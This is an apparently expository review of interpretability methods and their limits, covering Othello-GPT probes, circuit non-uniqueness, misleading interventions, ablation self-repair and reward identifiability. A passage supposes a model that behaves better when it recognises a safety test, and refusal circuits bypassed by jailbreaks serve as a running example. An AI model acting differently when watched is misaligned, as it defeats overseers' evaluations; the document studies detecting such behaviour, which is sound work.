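The edits cut the network's average error from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions. For a new board with eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it missed. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about one wrong prediction in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average after editing was 0.06. This is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because the network could not have learned those boards from its training data.

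Because it had a hidden layer, the probe itself might have computed the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The edits are evidence against this, since they changed the network's own predictions, but they did not show how the network stored the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the activations can stand for "black". Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer flipped a disc as well as gradient descent had, with 0.10 errors. The earlier linear probes had failed because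 they classified discs by color, while the network encoded them relative to the player about to move.

Nanda and colleagues also found positions where the network did not seem to need the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task.

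### What later Othello studies add

Later work repeated the main finding in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network gets from the board to a move. In one layer, short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Some neurons, for example, responded when a particular diagonal made a square legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern, then compared target positions, where that pattern made the square legal, with control positions, where a different pattern did. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1%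 of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.8% of the controls. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but in most positions something else sustained the prediction.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of two games. One was ordinary Othello, and in the other a move flipped only the outermost two trapped discs, so the same list of moves could lead to different boards. Directions learned from one game's boards could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's boards almost as well as that game's own directions. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the games share a board representation, while a small circuit in the middle layers determines which rules apply. Disabling the circuit reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves that were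 legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A test on typical positions would have made the circuit look almost unimportant.

The main challenge to the world-model reading comes from tests on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. They also gave transformers a little training on a new task, then scored how well each one's answers matched for move lists leading to the same board. On this scale, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. They cite earlier work that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model inside an Othello network.

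These results do not contradict the edits, which tested only the board representation's role in predicting legal moves. A network can use the representation to predict moves without using it when learning something new. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) takes a similar view in response to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The interventions are evidence that a board representation helps the network predict moves, and calling that representation a world model adds no evidence of further understanding.

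### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues' position paper sorts such conclusions using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, though some users get past its refusals with "jailbreak" prompts.

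| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention | Does replacing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether they are the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
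| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this jailbreak prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | What would happen with other prompts |

Othello-GPT's board probes are on the first rung of Pearl's causal ladder, association, and the board edits are on the second, intervention. Joshi and colleagues also put distributed alignment search (DAS) on the second rung, because the measure used to score it, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), summarises results over many pairs of inputs. A claim about one particular case also needs a causal model that specifies what stays the same when the activations change.

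Researchers can rerun a network under the same conditions, which they can't do with a patient in a medical trial. If they repeat a prompt with one set of activations changed and fix any random choices, they will see what the model would have done with that change. This shows the effect of changing those activations, but not what would have happened if only the model's representation of refusal had been different, because the edit may have changed other things too.

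In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used the ladder to classify the method and wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%), the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. The gap was two rungs in 23 of these claims and one rung in the other 76, typically when a paper replaced activations and then described the result as "the circuit". The mismatch was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

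The figure depends on how one reads conventional phrases. "The circuit," for example, may just mean the circuit the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues treated such phrases as harmless, the share fell to 47%. Language models did the classifying, with people checking a sample, and seven models agreed only moderately about the gaps. The study examined how readers could interpret the wording, so it doesn't estimate how many findings are wrong.

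### Sufficient and necessary parts

Calling a part "the" mechanism for a behaviour usually implies that the behaviour depends on it, but most interventions show only that changing the part is sufficient to change the behaviour. The part is necessary if the behaviour would not have occurred without it, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a counterfactual claim.

The difference between sufficient and necessary matters when a network can produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Suppose two parts can each detect a harmful request, and the model refuses if either does. Activating one of them makes the model refuse, so each is sufficient. Switching off only one doesn't stop the model from refusing, because the other still works, so neither is necessary. Someone who found only the first part could correctly report that it controls refusal, but would be wrong to expect that disabling it would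 prevent refusals. Othello-GPT may have this kind of redundancy, given its early move predictions in late positions and the moves it still predicted after Singh and colleagues switched off the relevant neurons.

Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, which Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda proposed in 2024. Researchers copy activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and check whether the behaviour appears. They also disrupt the same activations in a run that shows the behaviour, and check whether it disappears. In the refusal example, the second test would reveal that a backup exists, but researchers would have to disable several parts together to find it. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and these alone form 10,296 pairs.

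## What a passed intervention test leaves undecided

When a network is small enough, researchers can check every possible explanation of it instead of only the one they favour. Méloux and colleagues did this for a tiny XOR network and found that conflicting explanations can pass the same swap tests perfectly. An intervention can also mislead by making a network do something it never does on its own.

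### Many perfect explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues found the XOR network's 85 circuits and their many labellings by starting from the network. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry it out. XOR can be written in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers took two candidate algorithms, tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps with the predicted outcome. Even without redundant variants, 159 matches had a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. The swaps therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

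As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. But when networks with three neurons per layer were trained on up to six logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell until there were four gates and then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network trained on more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can enumerate their explanations. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

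The problem seems to persist in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce a model's behaviour on a task almost exactly. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can also change which circuit the search finds.

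Méloux and colleagues say that whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose, which they want researchers to state. Prediction and control may not require a unique explanation. If the purpose is to understand the network, they consider current tests too weak and think preferring simple explanations doesn't help much. They ask whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest combining several kinds of test and requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

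*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which combining tests leaves only one circuit. Two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a circuit, researchers keep its parts and set the others to 0. Keeping A, B or both reproduces the output, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Changing one part at a time rules out both of these smaller circuits. If the input is 1 and the researchers set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails the same test on B, so only the circuit with both parts passes.

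Real models have too many combinations of components to test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports swaps for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, but the model's 144 heads have about 10⁴³ subsets. Extra tests therefore rule out some explanations without guaranteeing that only one remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a network can run more than one algorithm for the same task, so several of the remaining explanations may be partly right. Researchers also can't assume that these explanations are interchangeable, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not.

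### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations as alignment maps, which keeps it clear of the theorem that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network. In that theorem, Sutter and colleagues consider algorithms that solve the network's task and allow any invertible map. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
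- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks. The idea behind the result is that a swap usually creates a combination of values that no input produces, so an unrestricted map can translate each such combination back into whatever activations give the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map is a lookup table with an entry for every swap, and the algorithm is in the table instead of the network.

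Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find such maps by using a second, invertible neural network as the alignment map. In their first task, a network compared two pairs of objects. When the map was restricted to rotations, IIA fell sharply in the trained network's third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. When the map was the invertible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the conclusion that the trained network stores its comparisons in the early layers depended on the restriction to rotations. The invertible network still reached an IIA of over 80% when the network being tested was untrained and had random weights.

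They then tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", the model should answer "Ann". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver's name came first or second. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect for models with random weights at every size tested. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. These results go further than the theorem, because a random network violates the theorem's fifth assumption.

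Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. They liken the construction to extreme overfitting. Held-out data is an obvious defence, but a held-out test is convincing only if its examples differ from the training examples in a way that a memorised map could not handle. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, but the nearly perfect scores also came from held-out sentences, which differed less from the training data.

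A second defence is to restrict the map to a simple kind, such as a rotation. A rotation applies the same linear transformation to every activation, so it cannot send each combination to a separately chosen place, and the theorem does not apply. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps scored well only once the model had learned the task. This defence assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. If it does not, a rotation may miss a variable that the network uses.

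*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds the linearity assumption plausible, because later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Assuming linearity is a good answer to the theorem as long as researchers state the assumption. But linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may add something the network does not do.

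### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons. The network copies a number x. Its activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

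Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Researchers swap only the coordinate along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. This adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful swap of x should produce the same output, but the third neuron, which normally carries x, has not changed. The output changed because the swap used the source value in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second neuron, which affects the output.

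Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Earlier work had traced the information about the order of the names to a few attention heads and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8 (an MLP is a block of ordinary neurons within a layer). Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. The table shows how far each swap moved the model towards the wrong name, where 100% means that the model favours neither name on average.

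| Swapped activations | Shift towards wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP did not move the model toward the wrong name, but swapping one direction within it moved the model almost halfway there. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. They expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs because many dimensions there are disconnected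 from the output. The 3,072 neurons in this MLP write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for disconnected parts can also reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, they removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction, and the swap from 1 to 5 then gave 1.8 instead of 5. The result was 1.8 because they left the remaining direction shorter than before. Rescaling it to its original length restores the 5, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. Either way, the test does not single out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this case, because rotating the hidden layer would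 exchange their roles.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failed search, and note that a large percentage shift in the gap between two answers' scores can mean little if the gap was small to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift is significant because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three shifts of this size would change it. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, since a direction fitted to one pair may only reproduce the source's answer.

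Méloux and colleagues observe that part of the disagreement is about purpose. A direction that reliably controls the output is useful whether or not the network normally uses it. But the comparison with the whole MLP is hard to dismiss for anyone claiming that the network does normally use it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, developed that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole state from the source run requires no training, so they treat its effect as the network's own effect at that location. They proved that the effects of swapping a state's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, swapping one learned direction in the final state moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as swapping the whole state did. Swapping the rest of the state must therefore have moved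 the verdict in the opposite direction by about twice the whole effect.

The excess came mostly from DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of the whole input, most of the excess in the final state disappeared across fourteen models. They also found locations where intervening on a learned direction changed the output but intervening on the whole state had no significant effect. They advise against reading such a result as evidence that the network uses that location.

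GPT-2's MLP direction fails this check, which supports Makelov and colleagues on their main example. But the check measures only the size of an effect. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network passes because it moves the output exactly as far as the whole state does, while the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust moves the output farther than the whole state does.

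### Parasite features

A direction can mislead even if it has no disconnected part. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear map that combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that steers the output, into what it calls a parasite feature. For example, the language model Pythia-1B represents the gender of a sentence's subject, and some direction in its activations makes a plural verb more likely. English verbs do not depend on gender, but when the researchers used such a map to swap "man" for "woman", the model shifted from "is" towards "are".

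They proved that such a map exists whenever the inputs form groups along the first direction that are tight and well separated enough relative to the distance the swap has to cover along the second. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Their learned maps also had strong effects on held-out examples, so ordinary held-out tests would not reveal the problem.

Unlike the idea that a verb's number depends on gender, the explanation in another case was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 with the value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had found no rotation that made such swaps work, but the swaps worked well when the team allowed a more flexible linear map within just two dimensions.

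The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them. They also moved activations around the plane and watched the output. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. When they repeated the analysis on subject-verb agreement, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

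Restricting the map still helps, since one-dimensional rotations did not find these features consistently. The geometric check also helps, though the paper does not fully define when two directions are unrelated. A high IIA from a linear map is therefore good evidence that researchers can control the output, but they need further tests to show that the network uses the proposed variable.

### Activations that no input produces

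A swap may also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. In language models, they tested DAS, sparse autoencoders, and a method that adds the average difference between two classes. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

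Such a shift can be harmless. It may have no effect on later layers, or it may leave the activations on the same side of every boundary that affects the output. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing the coordinate from 2 to 5 doesn't change the output, even if 5 never occurs naturally with the other coordinates' values.

Harmful shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In a small artificial network, they added the average difference between classes A and B to the activations of inputs from B. The answer changed to A, as expected, but for one input it changed only because a neuron that was inactive for every natural input became active. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context then changed the answer to a third class, C, which it would not have done with natural activations. An intervention can therefore appear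 to work in one context and have an unexpected effect in another.

To address this, they add a penalty during training. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the algorithm's variables, and penalise the distance between this average and the swapped activations. On a Llama-based language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, the penalty also improved IIA when they applied the learned map to classes outside its training set.

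The penalty does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. They conclude that any shift later layers can read might be harmful, but that a large enough set of test interventions is sufficient for many practical projects. Keeping activations close to natural ones also does not rule out every false explanation. *Parasite Features* points out that a swap can produce activations that the network naturally reaches from different inputs.

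### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation tests whether a network needs a component by removing the component's output or replacing it with an unrelated one. The result can mislead because networks can compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increased its effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads across several model families on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the drop in that score after they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Occasionally it exceeded the head's contribution,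 so the correct token scored higher without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. Before computing its output, the model divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the compensation.

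The result of an ablation test can depend on the method of ablation. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero caused amplification on all of the tokens to which the head contributed most, while replacing it with output from unrelated text did so on about 91% of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that the same two methods gave completely different results on one group of neurons.

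Researchers can partly correct for the problem by holding later components fixed during the ablation, or by disabling likely backups together. Holding the rest of the network fixed shows what a component contributes in the intact network, whereas letting the rest respond shows whether the network can do without the component. A large drop in performance is still informative if control ablations cause no such drop, but a small drop is weak evidence that the component was unused. For example, removing the two dimensions barely affected Llama's performance on addition, but other parts of the model may have compensated.

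## When several readouts are equally good for a task

Interventions usually rule out some explanations of a network but leave more than one. How much this matters depends on the question. The evidence settles a question exactly when the answer is the same for every readout consistent with that evidence. Sevetlidis's rule about which properties a network's behaviour fixes is the special case in which behaviour is the only evidence.

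People may still have to run an experiment to learn the answer to a settled question, but they don't have to choose between the readouts first. The criterion also depends on E containing the correct readout, because otherwise the readouts in E could all agree on a wrong answer.

### A plane without fixed axes

Suppose a language model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, and researchers have traced the good behaviour to a plane in its activation space. The plane seems to encode both whether the prompt is a test and whether its tone is formal, but the evidence doesn't show which direction encodes which. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane therefore give an acceptable readout, and E contains one readout for each rotation of the axes.

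To test whether removing the plane stops the behaviour, researchers subtract from each activation vector h the part that lies in the plane, UUᵀh, where the columns of U are the two axes, each of length 1. Rotating the axes replaces U with UR, where R is a rotation matrix. Since RRᵀ is the identity, (UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. Every member of E therefore leads to the same edit, so a single experiment is enough for all of them.

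The evidence does not show whether the first axis means "this is a test", because turning the axes by 90 degrees gives the first axis the meaning that the second one had. The turn changes an activation's coordinates from (3, 4) to (4, −3). An alarm that sounds when the first coordinate exceeds 3.5 would stay silent before the turn and sound after it. An alarm based on the distance from the origin would measure 5 in both cases, though it might also respond to a formal tone.

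If E allowed more than rotations, the evidence would settle different questions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) defines an equivalence class as everything that a chosen group of transformations can produce from one representation, and treats the choice of group as part of the claim. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) also allows changes of scale. The distance of 5 then has no fixed meaning, but the evidence still settles whether one activation lies twice as far out as another. Researchers cannot always choose the group freely. If a change to the weights alters the coordinates but not the network's outputs, a claim about the model has to hold both before and after the change.

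The same reasoning can guide the choice of tools. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) chooses its family of probes to suit the maps that connect the final layers of models with the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only a guarantee like the one in the example, which fixes the subspace for a group of related concepts but not the axes within it. They list as an open question how weak a guarantee can be and still make steering reliable.

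### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Researchers have worked this idea out most fully in reward learning, which infers an agent's goals from human behaviour or preferences. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it maximises the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

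*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a data source as a function f, where f(R) is the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited quantity. It describes a use as a function g, where g(R) might be an optimal policy. The data suffice for the use if f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. This is the criterion for a settled question, where E is the set of rewards that fit the data.

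In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are optimal. This is called potential shaping. Φ can assign any number to each state, but it must be zero wherever the task ends. Suppose a robot at a door can reach its charger through the hall or through the kitchen. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the door, 20 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

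| Route | Original rewards | Original total | Shaped rewards | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0, then 10 | 9 | −5, then 10 | 4 |
| Kitchen | 0, then 8 | 7.2 | 13, then −12 | 2.2 |

Both totals fall by 5, so the hall remains the better route. The robot gains γΦ on entering a room and loses Φ on leaving it one step later. That loss is discounted by γ, so the two cancel. Only the loss at the starting point remains, and it is the same for every route. Both reward functions therefore favor the same route, but they don't settle whether entering the kitchen is good in itself, since one gives it 0 and the other gives it 13.

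Another ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot's whole job is to cross a courtyard, and it arrives clean half the time and muddy half the time. A reward of 4 for either outcome averages 4, and so does a reward of 10 for arriving clean and −2 for arriving muddy. Expert behaviour in this courtyard can't distinguish the two rewards, however much of it we observe. In a wetter courtyard, where the robot arrives muddy 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 4, but the second averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. If staying put is worth 2, the robot should cross under the first reward and stay under the second.

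The error has no upper limit. Rewards of 134 and −126 also average 4 in the first courtyard, but they average −100 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that a reward can fit the original data and still have any average wherever the outcome probabilities have changed. More sophisticated processing of the same data cannot help, because anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous. The proof requires that the reward can vary with the outcome s′. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, this ambiguity would disappear.

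Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can provide more information. In a common idealised model, people make more mistakes when two pieces are close in value. For one setting of the model, they prefer the better piece 73% of the time if the total rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. We can therefore infer the size of the difference from the error rate. If people never made mistakes, we could infer only which piece is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every transition that can occur, including the separate rewards for arriving clean and muddy. Rewards for transitions that are impossible in the original environment stay undetermined. The proof also assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the model describes, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely.

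They also prove that combining two data sources narrows the class whenever each rules out something the other does not. Most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, so collecting data in several environments may help more. If investigators knew the average reward for crossing in each courtyard, they would have two equations for the two unknown rewards.

### World models that agree on values

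An agent that plans ahead can use a world model to estimate the value of each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such models need to agree only on the results of these calculations. One step of planning computes

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where r is the model's reward, v assigns a value to each state, and the average E covers the actions that policy π might choose and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same result for every combination of the two.

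For example, a robot vacuum's plan might leave a room untouched, half clean or fully clean, with values 0, 5 and 10. In reality, it leaves the room untouched half the time and fully clean half the time. A model that always predicts a half-clean room is wrong, but it gives the same average value as an accurate model, 5. A planner that uses only this average will choose equally well with either model. But a person who asks how often the plan leaves the room untouched will get 50% from the accurate model and 0% from the wrong one.

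Requiring the models to match on a second function, equal to 1 for an untouched room and 0 otherwise, excludes this wrong model and every other wrong model of these three outcomes. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions cannot enlarge the class, and that enough of them leave only the true model. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, 360 numbers describe how the states change. If models must match on 5 independent functions for policies that cover every action, at most 200 of these numbers remain free. With 10 independent functions, none remain free.

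One reason to stop earlier is that value-equivalent models can lead to better policies than models trained to predict the next state. Grimm and colleagues found this in several small environments, especially when they severely limited the models' capacity, presumably because the value-equivalent models used less of it on irrelevant detail. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea and again stresses that a model can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

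Choosing the right policies and functions requires knowing the task in advance. Grimm and colleagues partly avoid this requirement. They point out that an agent can represent only certain policies and values, and that a model equivalent for all of those is as good as any other for the agent's own planning. But a supervisor may want answers about things the agent's values leave out, such as how often rooms stay untouched.

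An agent's model may not be accurate enough even for the agent's own use. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choices, without reconstructing the board or screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It then compared each model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the true rewards.

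The predictions were accurate over short horizons but grew worse over longer ones, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

This affected planning. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide its search towards promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. They had also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model, so the test isolates the model's contribution and does not show how MuZero usually performs. They conclude that the guidance normally keeps the search where the model is accurate. Since the model was inexact even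 for the agent's own policy, some of the failure came from ordinary prediction error, not from choosing too wide a class.

### Comparing interpretations directly

Other researchers try to define directly which interpretations count as equivalent or acceptable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use transformations that leave something important unchanged. For a given user, they require four things:

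- The user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into human terms and then predicting must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
- The model keeps only the information relevant to the task.
- Translation preserves what each word applies to. "Black" can become "noir", for example, but not "un".
- The model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about. A model that computes XOR might be interpretable to a researcher but not to a student who can reason only about weighted sums.

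*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, turns a similar list into measurements. It counts a model's concept of size as correct if one object scores higher than another whenever the user would call it larger, no matter by how much. Any increasing rescaling of the score is therefore acceptable, so the score can be used to tell whether one apple is larger than another, but not whether it is twice as large.

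To test this condition, the researchers coloured a picture of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong reds and compared how three vision-language models ranked the results. The models disagreed in most cases, and two of them could change their answer when the same two pictures were shown in the opposite order. For one of those two, Moondream2, the researchers ignored the written answers and instead ranked the pictures by matching their internal representations to reference pictures of known redness. This ranking was perfect, so the model had the information, and the errors came from the usual way of reading it out.

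Another measurement tests whether a model's output can change while the proposed explanation stays the same. A score of 0 means the output can't change, and 1 is the worst score. The reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out to explain its answers scored above 0.8. Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, scored below 0.1 using only about 500 of its 33,000 concepts. The measurement covers only tiny changes around a particular input, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone rewrote Qwen's reasoning.

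Barbiero and colleagues found that when training merely encourages these symmetries, they hold approximately and only on the training distribution, whereas symmetries built into the architecture also hold on unfamiliar inputs. Building them in is a promising but incomplete answer to distribution shift, because in the interpretable language models they trained, the match between the model's concepts and human ones came from training. The architecture can guarantee how the output depends on a variable labelled "red", but not that the variable still tracks redness in a new setting.

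Joshi and colleagues raise two further objections to defining interpretability by symmetries. First, the definition does not yet explain which practical failures follow from violating a symmetry. Second, researchers who prefer human concepts may overlook parts of a model that affect its behaviour but don't match any human concept.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids human concepts. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and it tests for this without writing either interpretation down. The method makes variants of each network by changing only components that don't contribute to the behaviour, so the interpretation should stay the same. It then checks whether a variant of the first network more closely resembles another variant of the same network or a variant of the second, measuring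 resemblance by how well a linear map converts one variant's representations into the other's.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of comparisons in which the two variants of the same network are closer. When both networks have the same interpretation, p should be about 0.5, which gives a congruity of about 1. When variants of the same network are always closer, p is 1 and congruity is 0.

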